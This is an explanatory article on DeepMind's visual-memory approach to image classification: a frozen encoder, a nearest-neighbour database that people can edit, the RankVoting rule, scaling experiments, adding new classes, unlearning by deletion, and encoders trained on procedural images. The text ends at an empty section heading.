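# "Towards flexible perception with visual memory" by Robert Geirhos and colleagues

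## What does the paper propose, and how does the system classify an image?

*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), by Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, is about image classification, the task of giving a photograph one label from a list of categories such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". It argues that a classifier should keep its knowledge in a database of labelled examples that people can read and edit, and should consult that database for every new image.

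"Towards flexible perception with visual memory" addresses the problem that the world keeps changing while a trained network stays the same. Manufacturers release new products, and annotators discover that some old labels were wrong. A conventional classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights through many small corrections, and each training image slightly changes a great many of them. Afterwards, no particular group of weights holds the information about zebras, so nobody can correct that information alone. Geirhos and colleagues compare training to carving knowledge into stone.

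An engineer can continue training the network on new data, which is called fine-tuning, but Nakata, Ng and colleagues (2022) describe problems with this in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*. If the engineer uses only the new images, the network loses part of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on old and new images together means repeating the full training computation with every update.

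Geirhos and colleagues propose splitting the classifier into two parts, an encoder and a visual memory. The encoder is a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar images should get similar embeddings. The encoder is frozen, so its weights never change. The visual memory is a database of embeddings, each stored with its image's label. To classify a new image (the query), the system computes the query's embedding, finds the stored examples with the most similar embeddings, and takes a vote among the labels of these nearest neighbours. Because the information about which images have which labels is stored in the database, users can change it by editing the database's entries.

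The division between encoder and memory is not clean, because the encoder learned from its own training data which images count as similar. If it gives two species of warbler almost the same embedding, even many correctly labelled warbler images in the memory will not separate them reliably. Editing the memory also leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so deleting an image from the memory does not remove anything the encoder may have learned from it.

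All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind. Robert Geirhos, Priyank Jaini, Austin Stone and Sourabh Medapati were joint core contributors, and the other four were Xi Yi, George Toderici, Abhijit Ogale and Jonathon Shlens. Geirhos was already known for comparing machine vision with human vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested people and a standard network, ResNet-50, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the surface, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

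### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists described classification by stored examples decades before anyone could make it work well on photographs. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people judge an item's category entirely from memories of individual examples, or exemplars. In their account, a new item brings similar remembered items to mind. Prototype theory, the main rival, held that people form a summary of each category, such as an average bird, and compare new items with it.

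Robert Nosofsky gave exemplar theory an influential mathematical form in 1986. His model assumes that people both identify and categorize things by comparing them with individually stored exemplars (Nosofsky, 1988, *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*). In the model, a person is more likely to choose a category when the summed similarity between the new item and the remembered members of that category is higher. One of the voting rules below has nearly the same form.

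The psychologists' dispute has a rough counterpart in computer vision. The last layer of a standard classifier holds one weight vector for each class, and, as Nakata and colleagues explain, the network maps images of a class to embeddings highly similar to that vector. The vector resembles a prototype. A visual memory stores the exemplars instead, so no single vector has to represent the whole class, and the class can occupy several separate regions of the embedding space (kitchen clocks in one, church clocks in another).

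Machine learning researchers call the general approach instance-based learning. Its best-known form is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which stores its training examples and labels a new item according to the k stored examples most like it. *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (2021) describes how researchers return to kNN each time a new kind of trained model appears, to ask whether it is still useful. The main difficulty with photographs had always been measuring similarity. A pixel-by-pixel comparison can rate a white dog on grass as closer to a sheep on grass than to a black dog on a sofa. Modern encoders removed much of this difficulty. The 2021 paper builds on the finding that embeddings from vision transformers trained without labels already support excellent kNN classification.

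By 2022 Nakata and colleagues, at the memory-chip maker Kioxia, had built most of the system that the DeepMind paper describes. Their external database held an embedding and a label for each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. Their encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and they did not change its weights. They labelled each test image by majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the database, and 79.8% of these labels were correct (top-1 accuracy).

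They also measured how much the results depend on the encoder by running three encoders in the same kNN system. A version of CLIP scored 74.0% on ImageNet and 74.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 74.9%, but much lower on CIFAR-100, at 64.7%. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored only 26.7% and 23.2%. Masked autoencoders classify ImageNet well after fine-tuning, so their embeddings do contain useful information. But a nearest-neighbour search relies on images of similar things being close together, and nothing in the masked autoencoder's training objective explicitly rewards this. A strong vision network is therefore not always a suitable encoder for a visual memory.

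Retrieval from a labelled memory was not new in 2024. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), which adopts the design, credits the split between how knowledge is represented and what knowledge is stored to Geirhos and six other papers, the oldest from 2015. Geirhos and his DeepMind colleagues also came to present their work more modestly. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, they wrote that editing the knowledge in a trained network is "nearly impossible". In the version published in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they called it "hard" and added that their system builds on "well-established components" (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2025). The conference's page for their poster, presented on 17 July 2025, still has the older wording.

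Both changes make the abstract more accurate. Fine-tuning can edit a network, although it requires more training and has side effects, so "nearly impossible" was too strong. The encoders, the similarity measure and the search software already existed. "Towards flexible perception with visual memory" mostly adds breadth by testing one simple design for adding data (from single images up to a billion), removing data, and inspecting and correcting decisions. It also introduces a new rule for counting the neighbours' votes.

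### From photograph to nearest neighbours

To build the memory, the system passes each labelled image through the frozen encoder once and stores the resulting embedding with the image's label. Ordinary training would go through the same images many times and adjust the weights after every batch. Later classification doesn't use the images themselves, but anyone who wants to look at the neighbours behind a decision has to keep them.

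Geirhos and colleagues use two families of encoder, CLIP and DINOv2. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions or labels. In the results, ViT-L14 refers to a large vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Both families include one.

A query must go through the same encoder that produced the memory, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. The hundredth number in a CLIP embedding, for example, has no relation to the hundredth number in a DINOv2 embedding. Switching to a better encoder therefore means embedding the whole memory again.

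The system then compares the query with the stored embeddings by cosine similarity. This treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For a query embedding q and a stored embedding z,

similarity(q, z) = (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖)

where q · z is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖z‖ are the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Take embeddings of only two numbers: (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) give exactly 1, because length makes no difference. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Real neighbours can be very close on this scale. For one photograph of a tiger cat, Nakata and colleagues list the five nearest ImageNet images at distances between 0.031 and 0.060.

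The search can be exact for a memory the size of ImageNet. If every stored embedding has length 1, a single matrix multiplication gives the query's similarity to all of them. A DINOv2 ViT-L14 embedding has 1,024 numbers, so comparing one query with 1.28 million images takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, far fewer than the tens of billions the encoder needs to embed the query.

With a billion stored images, an exact search would need about a trillion multiplications per query, and the embeddings would take up about four terabytes at ordinary precision. For large memories, Geirhos and colleagues therefore use ScaNN, a Google library for approximate search. ScaNN sorts the stored embeddings into groups in advance and searches only the groups closest to the query. It ranks the candidates using compressed copies of their embeddings, then compares the best ones more accurately. It occasionally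 misses a true neighbour, but one omission seldom changes the result when many neighbours vote.

### Four ways to count the votes

The search returns k neighbours in order of similarity. Each adds some weight to its own label, and the label with the largest total wins. Geirhos and colleagues compare four rules, which differ only in how they set the weights:

- Plurality voting gives every neighbour a weight of 1, so the most frequent label wins.
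- Distance voting gives a neighbour less weight the greater its cosine distance from the query.
- Softmax voting also uses similarity, but through an exponential function. A neighbour with similarity s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The number τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the vote favours the closest neighbours.
- RankVoting, the paper's own rule, ignores the size of the distances and uses only the order. A neighbour's weight is 1/(2 + rank).

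Softmax voting is the rule that resembles Nosofsky's model, in which similarity commonly falls off exponentially with distance and the similarities add up within each category. The weights depend heavily on the temperature, τ. At τ = 0.1, a neighbour whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. At τ = 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the nearest neighbour more or less determines the result alone.

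Suppose that five neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are labelled A, A, B, B, B. Plurality voting chooses B by three votes to two. With ranks counted from 0, RankVoting gives the neighbours weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The total for A is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, and the total for B is 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or about 0.62, so A wins. A also wins if the ranks are counted from 1.

Weighting neighbours by rank does not always give the right answer. Nakata and colleagues show a query image of a tiger whose five nearest neighbours are labelled, in order, tiger, tiger cat, tiger cat, tiger and tiger cat. All three "tiger cat" labels are annotation errors, and they made the majority vote return "tiger cat". RankVoting would have returned the same wrong answer, by 0.75 to 0.70. Weighting can reduce the influence of distant neighbours, but it cannot detect a false label on a close one.

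Geirhos and colleagues tested the voting rules on ImageNet, with the training images as the memory. Their own rule and softmax voting, the strongest alternative, performed almost equally well.

| Encoder and number of neighbours | Softmax voting | RankVoting |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L14, best number for each rule | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L14, 100 neighbours | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L14, 100 neighbours | 78.2% | 79.7% |

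RankVoting's advantage appears when the number of neighbours is too large. It does not raise DINOv2's best accuracy, but going from the best setting to 100 neighbours lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points with RankVoting and 0.7 with softmax voting. With CLIP at 100 neighbours, RankVoting beats softmax voting by 1.5 points, or about 750 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. RankVoting's 79.7% with CLIP almost exactly matches what Nakata and colleagues had reported for CLIP with a plain majority vote, which suggests that a well-chosen number of neighbours can provide much of the same benefit.

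Stability is still useful in a memory that people keep editing, because the right number of neighbours depends on how many examples each class has. If the system retrieves 100 neighbours for an image whose class has only 20 stored examples, at least 80 of them will come from other classes. An engineer can tune the number once for a fixed dataset, but the best value will change as a memory grows and shrinks. A rule that still works when the number is poorly chosen saves repeated tuning.

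The weights explain this tolerance. With 100 neighbours, the nearest ten hold 48% of the total weight under RankVoting, against 10% under plurality voting, and the farthest fifty together hold about 16%. Distant neighbours can therefore change the result of a close vote, but rarely that of a clear one. Softmax voting gives the nearest neighbours much more weight only if their similarities differ enough relative to the temperature. CLIP's similarities may be too close together for this. In the two examples that Nakata and colleagues print, the five nearest neighbours lie within 0.03 of one another, so at a temperature of 0.1 the first would get at most a third more weight than the fifth. This is a plausible reason for the larger gap with CLIP, since RankVoting's weights depend only on the order of the neighbours, not on how close their similarities are.

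However, RankVoting ignores how close each neighbour is to the query. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1/2 whether it is a near-duplicate of the query or only the least dissimilar image in the memory. A user therefore can't tell from the vote alone that the memory contains nothing like the query, and has to check the distances separately.

The rule is parameter-free, as Geirhos and colleagues call it, only in the loose sense that it has no temperature that an engineer must match to the spread of a particular encoder's similarities. Somebody still had to choose the 2 in the formula, which is an offset, and they vary it in the appendix. A small offset concentrates the vote on the first few neighbours, while a very large one makes all the weights nearly equal, which brings back plurality voting. In the five-neighbour example above, A still wins with an offset of 4, but with an offset of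 5, B wins by 0.38 to 0.37.

The choice of voting rule changes accuracy by a point or so at most in these comparisons. Two alternatives to voting raise accuracy by more. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same frozen encoder, scores higher than any of the four voting rules. The other alternative gives the neighbours and their labels to Gemini, Google's vision-language model, which picks the image's label.

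## How accurate is it, and what can be added without retraining?

The linear probe learns one weight vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then no longer needs the training images. On DINOv2 ViT-L14 it labels 86.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The memory with RankVoting can be edited, but its accuracy is 83.6%, which is 2.7 percentage points lower, or about 1,350 fewer correct labels on the 50,000 images. This is probably because training lets the probe emphasise the parts of an embedding that separate ImageNet's classes. Cosine similarity gives every entry the same weight, including entries that mostly reflect background or lighting.

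With the best encoder, the search finds the correct label at least once among a query's 100 nearest neighbours in close to 98% of cases. The vote still gives the wrong answer for about 16% of images, so most errors occur even though the search found the correct label.

Re-ranking is meant to recover these cases. In 2024 Geirhos and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each query image together with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked for the query's label. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, 2.2 points above the linear probe. With the query image alone, Gemini scored 69.6%. The neighbours may help both by showing Gemini similar images and by revealing, through their labels, which names ImageNet uses, but the experiment does not separate these effects. The names matter because "laptop", for example, counts as wrong for an image that ImageNet labels "notebook". The drawback of re-ranking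 is that every query now needs a large trained model, and nobody can recompute its choice by adding up votes.

Encoders have improved since then. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 86.6% for its encoder, slightly higher than the linear probe's accuracy on DINOv2 ViT-L14. But linear-probe accuracy has also risen by about as much. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents Meta's successor to DINOv2, gives probe scores for several recent encoders, including SigLIP 2, a Google encoder of the same general type as CLIP.

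| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L14 | 83.6% | 86.3% | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, shortened training run | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 |
| DINOv3 7B, as released | 85.4% | 88.4% | 3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 86.4% | 89.1% | 2.7 |

The last two rows combine nearest-neighbour scores from Ranzinger and colleagues with probe scores from *DINOv3*. The two teams used different test settings, so the differences in those rows are approximate. Better encoders raise both scores but hardly change the gap, so the flexible memory still scores about three points lower than the probe. A larger encoder does not always make a better memory. A DINOv3 model with 841 million weights scored 85.8% with nearest neighbours, slightly more than the version with 6.7 billion.

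The probe is also easier to change than a network trained end to end. *CanViT* (2026) computed all the embeddings from the five smaller DINOv3 vision transformers once and saved them to disk, then trained linear probes on them. Anyone who keeps such a file can refit the probe to new labels without rerunning the encoder on the old images. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and DINOv2 ViT-L14 embeddings, that means adjusting about a million weights, compared with 300 million in the encoder. The memory is most convenient when edits are frequent or concern only a few images, since an inserted example takes effect at once.

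### New classes and new species

A linear probe has no weight vector for a class outside its training data, so someone has to refit it before it can predict that class. With a visual memory, adding labelled images of the class is enough. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a dataset of 64 classes chosen not to overlap with ImageNet's. They added NINCO's images and labels to a memory containing ImageNet's, so the system had 1,064 classes to choose from for every query. With RankVoting, it labelled 87.4% of the NINCO queries correctly. ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, depending on the voting rule, which is equivalent to 10 to 20 images out of 50,000.

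Unsurprisingly, the insertion reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly. A NINCO image can affect an ImageNet query only if it is among that query's nearest neighbours, and NINCO's creators excluded anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. Adding another terrier breed to ImageNet's many dog classes would be a harder test. The system also did better on NINCO than on ImageNet, which suggests that the new classes were fairly easy to tell apart.

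The NINCO classes were new to the memory, but the encoder, DINOv2, may have seen the same kinds of object in its training images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the classes were new to the encoder too, because NINCO queries lie farther from their 100 nearest neighbours than ImageNet queries do. But that distance depends on what the memory contains. A typical ImageNet class has more than a thousand training images, so an ImageNet query can easily have 100 close neighbours, while a query from a class with few or no stored examples cannot. The distance therefore doesn't show whether DINOv2 had seen such objects in training.

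The encoder's training images may well have included things similar to the added classes. The DINOv3 team added ready-made research datasets to its web images, including ImageNet-22k, which covers about 22,000 categories, and says it followed DINOv2's example. The choice of training images matters a great deal for fine distinctions. In a comparison within *DINOv3*, an encoder trained on unselected web images reached 70.1% on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while one trained on web images selected for their similarity to existing research datasets reached 86.0%. A memory can add a class without retraining, but how well the system recognizes that class depends on whether the encoder's training covered similar things.

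Geirhos and colleagues used iNaturalist to simulate the discovery of a new species. The dataset has 10,000 species classified at seven levels, from kingdom to species. They left one species out, stored 50 images of each of the other 9,999, and tested the system on images of the missing one. Then they added images of that species step by step, up to 50. They repeated this for every species and averaged the results.

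In this experiment, the system classifies an image by starting at the top of the taxonomic tree and choosing one branch at each level, rather than by the neighbours' vote. For each branch, it collects the distances from the new image to the branch's stored images, and the distances among those stored images. If the new image belongs to the branch, the two sets of distances should have similar distributions. The system compares them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and follows the branch with the best match. It never goes back up the tree, so it cannot correct a wrong choice made near the top.

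With no stored image of the new species, the system could not name it, but it chose the right genus 35.2% of the time, while random guessing would almost never succeed. A perfect score was impossible because when a species is the only one in its genus, the memory has no images of that genus until someone adds one. Five to ten images were enough to substantially improve accuracy at the species level. More images also improved accuracy at the higher levels, presumably because they provided closer matches within the correct group at each level.

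### From a thousand images to a billion

Adding more images of existing classes also helps. With a single stored image per class, DINOv2 ViT-L14 correctly classifies 59% of ImageNet's validation images. Smaller encoders need more stored images to do equally well. The small DINOv2 model with all 1.28 million ImageNet images performs about as well as the base model with 150,000 and the large model with 70,000.

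An engineer can therefore choose between a bigger encoder and a bigger memory. The small model has 21 million weights and the large one 300 million. The corresponding DINOv3 models need about 12 billion and 163 billion operations per image, so the small model needs less than a tenth of the computation. But at four bytes per number, the small model and its 1.28 million embeddings of 384 numbers take up more storage, about 2.1 gigabytes compared with about 1.5 for the large model and its 70,000 embeddings.

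To go beyond ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues drew on JFT-3B, Google's internal collection of about three billion images. They ignored JFT's own labels and used pseudo-labels, which are labels that another model assigns. They kept only the images whose pseudo-label corresponded to an ImageNet class and combined them with ImageNet's training images. For the large encoder, the error on ImageNet's validation images roughly follows this curve, where N is the number of stored images:

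log10(error in %) = 2.0704 − 0.9434 × log10(log10 N)

For a million images, log10 N is 6, and log10 6 is 0.778. Multiplying by 0.9434 gives 0.734, which leaves 1.336 on the right-hand side, and 10 to the power of 1.336 is about 22. The same calculation for other sizes, and with the curve that Geirhos and colleagues fitted for the small encoder, gives these errors:

| Stored images | Small encoder | Large encoder |
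|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 63% | 42% |
| One million | 29% | 22% |
| One billion | 19% | 15% |

Because of the double logarithm, error falls very slowly as the memory grows. The first thousandfold increase in memory size removes about 20 percentage points of the large encoder's error, and the second removes about 7. If the curve continued to hold, the memory would match the linear probe's error of 13.7% at roughly six billion images. Halving the error reached at a billion images would take several billion billion images.

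The quality of the stored images also matters. ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with human labels, give an error of 16.4%. On the curve, the same number of pseudo-labelled images gives an error of 21%, and reaching 16.4% takes over 100 million. A well-chosen image with a checked label therefore appears to be worth many pseudo-labelled ones. The figures from the curve are rough, because a smooth curve across six orders of magnitude cannot be exact at every point.

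Geirhos and colleagues describe this expansion as happening "without any training". That is true of the encoder and the memory, but the pseudo-labels came from ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion weights that Google had already trained on labelled JFT images. JFT's original labels, which the experiment set aside, therefore still influenced the pseudo-labels. ViT-22B is also the better classifier. A linear probe on its embeddings scores 89.5% on ImageNet, according to the results that *DINOv3* reproduces. The billion-image memory transfers some of this accuracy to a much smaller model. The experiment does not show how accurate a billion-image memory would be without such a labeller.

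### Images unlike ImageNet

A larger memory might help most with images that differ from ImageNet's ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tried five test sets that use ImageNet's classes but vary more than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they are difficult, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-ReaL only corrects the labels of the original validation images.

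| DINOv2 ViT-L14 with | A | R | Sketch | V2 | ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 74.4% | 59.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet memory | 58.8% | 62.8% | 61.5% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| JFT memory | 61.1% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 77.6% | 88.2% |
| JFT memory and Gemini | 69.6% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 90.5% |

The JFT memory beats the ImageNet memory on all five sets. The largest gains are 10.9 points on renditions and 6.5 on sketches. JFT's web images could explain these gains if they include artwork and drawings, because a drawn query could then have drawn neighbours. Without re-ranking, the JFT memory beats the linear probe only on ImageNet-Sketch. It trails the probe by 10.2 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, and re-ranking with Gemini does not close that gap.

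The probe in this comparison was trained only on ImageNet, while the JFT memory holds hundreds of times as many images. Geirhos and colleagues do not report results for a probe trained on the same JFT images and pseudo-labels, which would show how much of the gain comes from storing examples and how much from having more data.

Changing the encoder has a much larger effect on these images than enlarging the memory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Visual Memory (flexible perception)* lists results that the DeepMind team released for each of the 47,500 images in ImageNet-A, -R and -V2. All the encoders used the same ImageNet memory and only the nearest neighbour. The small DINOv2 encoder got 37% right, the base version 48% and the large version 57%. Later encoders continue the trend. A linear probe on DINOv3's large model, which is about the size of DINOv2 ViT-L14, scores 88.1% on ImageNet-R. That is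 well above the 81.4% that a billion stored images and Gemini achieved together, although the DINOv3 test used larger images.

### When the world changes

None of these tests involves time, although the proposal assumes that classifiers go out of date. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues sorted 951,176 Flickr photographs of 107 classes into five periods between 2007 and 2020. They then trained linear probes on one period and tested them on the others. With the base DINOv2 encoder and 200 training images per class, accuracy outside the training period fell by 3.8% on average and by up to 7.2%. It fell most for human-made objects such as cars and laptops, and least for animals. Probes trained on recent photographs also did worse on old ones.

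Pégeot and colleagues tested whether fresh data helps when the encoder stays frozen, though not with a nearest-neighbour memory. In one experiment they retrained the probe on all images up to a given period. In another they stored only the average embedding of each class, updated it as new images arrived, and gave each query the label of the closest average. Over all five periods, the retrained probe averaged 94.1% and the class-average method 92.6%. Updating reduced the loss of accuracy on past periods but did not help with future ones. Fresh examples therefore seem to recover much of the lost accuracy, as long as someone keeps collecting and labelling them.

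These results concern an outdated classifier on top of a recent encoder. Meta released DINOv2 in 2023, and the newest photographs in the study are older than that. A stricter test would use objects that first appeared after the encoder was trained. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a strong shift in the data may require a new encoder.

In *Memory-Modular Classification*, Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole memory rather than just adding examples. Their system keeps CLIP frozen but adds a small trained module with 6.3 million weights. For each new set of classes, the team searches the web for images using each class name and takes text about the class from Wikipedia. The system retrieves the 32 images and 32 texts closest to the query, and the module blends them into the query's embedding, using learned weights to set how much each item counts. The system then compares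 the result with each class's summary, an average of 16 representative images or texts. When the classes change, the team replaces the memory and the summaries without retraining the module.

The team trained the module on four images from each ImageNet class and tested it on ten other datasets, each with a new memory of images collected from the web. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 59.9% for plain nearest neighbours. It gained 14 points on pet breeds and almost nothing on car models, and it was less accurate than the plain method on aircraft (26.3% compared with 29.6%).

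The extra text explains a large part of the advantage. On 200 ImageNet classes that the module had not trained on, the full system scored 83.0% and plain nearest neighbours scored 76.4%. When Kang and colleagues removed the text from the memory, the trained module's score fell to 76.2%, about the same as the plain method. On bird species, the module without text still scored 71.2%, compared with 67.9% for plain nearest neighbours. Training a module to combine the neighbours therefore helps with some fine distinctions, but for everyday objects the gain came from adding text.

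Kang and colleagues also found that a linear probe becomes more accurate than retrieval once there are enough labelled images. With four labelled images per class, a probe on CLIP scored 72.1% on the same 200 classes, behind both plain nearest neighbours (77.2%) and the trained module (82.8%). With 16 images the probe overtook plain nearest neighbours, and with 128 it overtook the module too, by 86.9% to 85.7%. Both retrieval methods could also draw on images from the web, which the probe could not, so the comparison favours them when labels are scarce. Geirhos and colleagues had written that training a classifier would typically fail with only five to ten images of a new species. On these easier classes, the probe still worked with so few images, though less accurately than retrieval.

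The replaceable memory still depended on the pretrained encoder. When Kang and colleagues trained their system from scratch, it classified only 2.4% of the ImageNet test images correctly. They warn that medical or industrial images may need an encoder trained for those fields.

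## Can data really be removed by deleting it from the memory?

People sometimes withdraw consent for the use of a photograph after an engineer has trained a classifier on it. The European Union's privacy law gives them a right to request deletion. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) traces research on machine unlearning to that right. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Ideally, the result is the same model that training from scratch without those data would have produced.

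Deleting an image from the training data does not change the weights of a network already trained on it. Each training step started from the weights that earlier steps had produced, so nobody can simply subtract one image's contribution afterwards. Retraining from scratch without the image removes its contribution but takes about as much compute as the original training. A method called SISA reduces the compute needed by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that only one model has to be retrained after an image is deleted. Most other methods keep the trained weights and adjust them, for example by training the network on random labels for the unwanted images.

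Such adjustments only approximate retraining. Liu reports that in a 2023 competition on face images, retrained models scored about 0.19 on the organizers' measure of forgetting, while the winning method scored about 0.12 and a simple baseline about 0.06. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares common methods with retraining, image by image, and finds that the methods distort predictions for examples close to the deleted ones, a problem that averages can hide.

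Geirhos and colleagues take three tests of unlearning from Liu:

- Efficiency: how fast is the method compared with retraining?
- Model utility: does it harm performance on the remaining data or on other tasks?
- Forgetting quality: how completely does the model forget the data?

Geirhos and colleagues answer that deletion from a visual memory is "lightning fast", does no harm and is complete. They give no measurements for this, but the answers follow from the design if the deleted image wasn't used to train the encoder. The encoder processes each image separately, so deleting one entry leaves exactly the same memory as if that image had never been added. The encoder and the voting rule are also the same, so the system answers every query just as it would if it had never contained the image.

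"No harm" here means no harm beyond what retraining would cause. Deleting many useful examples does lower accuracy, as the 59% score with one stored image per class shows. Even after complete forgetting, the system can still classify a deleted image correctly. If someone submits a deleted photograph of a school bus, the remaining school bus images will probably still outvote those of other classes. Liu makes the same point about retrained models, which may classify a removed example correctly because they learned from similar ones.

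In practice, the deletion has to cover everything computed from the image. For instance, ScaNN's groups depend on the embeddings in the memory when an engineer built the index, so strict removal means rebuilding the index. Someone also has to find and delete any near-duplicates of the image.

### What the encoder has already seen

The main limitation, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, is that unlearning remains difficult if the encoder was trained on the images in question. They recommend training the encoder on safe, general data, such as a public image dataset, and using the memory alone for anything that may need to be deleted.

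Geirhos and colleagues' own main setup does not meet this condition for ImageNet. According to *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), the encoder's 142 million training images include all 14.2 million images of ImageNet-22k, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues also used each of ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training images as a search query and added 32 similar web images for each. These 41 million web images make up 29% of the training set.

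Deleting an ImageNet photograph from the memory does not change the encoder, which was trained on that photograph and on other images selected for their similarity to it. Removing this influence exactly would require retraining two models, because DINOv2's developers trained ViT-L14 to imitate a larger model that had learned from the same data. The NINCO images, which Geirhos and colleagues use as their example of unlearning, are better suited to removal by deletion because NINCO is not among DINOv2's listed sources. However, the web images in DINOv2's training data could include some of the same photographs.

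The remaining influence of a single ImageNet image is probably small. Oquab and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet-22k with and without the ImageNet-1k classes, and leaving them out lowered accuracy on ImageNet-1k only from 85.9% to 85.3%. This makes the recommendation easier to follow, since an encoder can work well on classes that were left out of its training data. But a small effect on accuracy does not prove that the weights hold no trace of a particular photograph.

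How much the trace matters depends on why the data is deleted. Liu distinguishes between withdrawing access to data, which may require proof of removal, and correcting a model's mistakes, where a good practical result can be enough. The visual memory suits corrections well because DINOv2 learned without labels. A wrong ImageNet label exists only in the memory, so deleting the entry removes the label's effect entirely.

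### An encoder trained without photographs

Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz and three colleagues at MIT responded to this problem in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, which they presented at ICML in 2025. They trained the encoder on procedural data, which consists of abstract images generated by simple code. All the real photographs are in the memory, where users can delete them.

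The images start as the output of shaders, small graphics programs that draw coloured patterns. To make one training image, the team's best method takes three shader images and groups the pixels of the first by colour. These groups form a mask that determines how to combine the other two. It then blends several such combinations, because encoders trained on unblended shader images tend to learn shortcuts that do not transfer to other images. The team trained a small vision transformer on the blended images to give part of an image an embedding similar to that of the whole.

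For comparison, the team trained the same network with the same settings on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. They then tested each encoder with nearest neighbours on ImageNet and on three datasets of flowers, birds and food:

| Encoder's training data | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% |
| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% |
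| Procedural images | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% |
| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

The procedural encoder beats the Places encoder on all three specialized datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that Places teaches the network associations between parts of scenes that do not help with flowers or birds, while abstract shapes and textures teach more general skills. But on ImageNet, the procedural encoder is 9.4 percentage points behind Places and 31 points behind the encoder trained on ImageNet itself. DINOv2's encoder, also a small vision transformer, reaches 79% on ImageNet with nearest neighbours. The comparison is not controlled, because DINOv2's encoder had far more training data and a larger model to imitate, but it shows how much accuracy a user would currently give up for complete separation.

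The team attributes the gap to what the encoder can learn about objects. A bicycle wheel's hub and spokes often appear together in photographs, so training on photographs gives them similar representations even though they look different. An encoder that has never seen a wheel represents them as separate things. For a picture of a weighing scale, the procedural encoder separated the metal body, the dial and the pointer, then retrieved an image with similar-looking regions but the wrong label. The evidence consists of visualized examples, which make the explanation plausible but do not measure how many errors it accounts for.

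Training a linear classifier on the procedural embeddings raises ImageNet accuracy from 37.9% to 47.3%. But this training puts information from real images back into weights, so each deletion would require refitting the classifier.

Results were better on medical images, where deletion matters more than it does for flowers. The team compared nearest-neighbour accuracy on ten sets of small medical images with the best results of conventionally trained networks in the datasets' original paper. An encoder trained on plain shader images beat those results on seven of the ten sets. The encoder with the best ImageNet score did so on only five, so the best choice of procedural images depends on the task. On tissue images, even the best procedural encoder scored 58.7%, well below the original 70.3%.

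### Other systems with removable data

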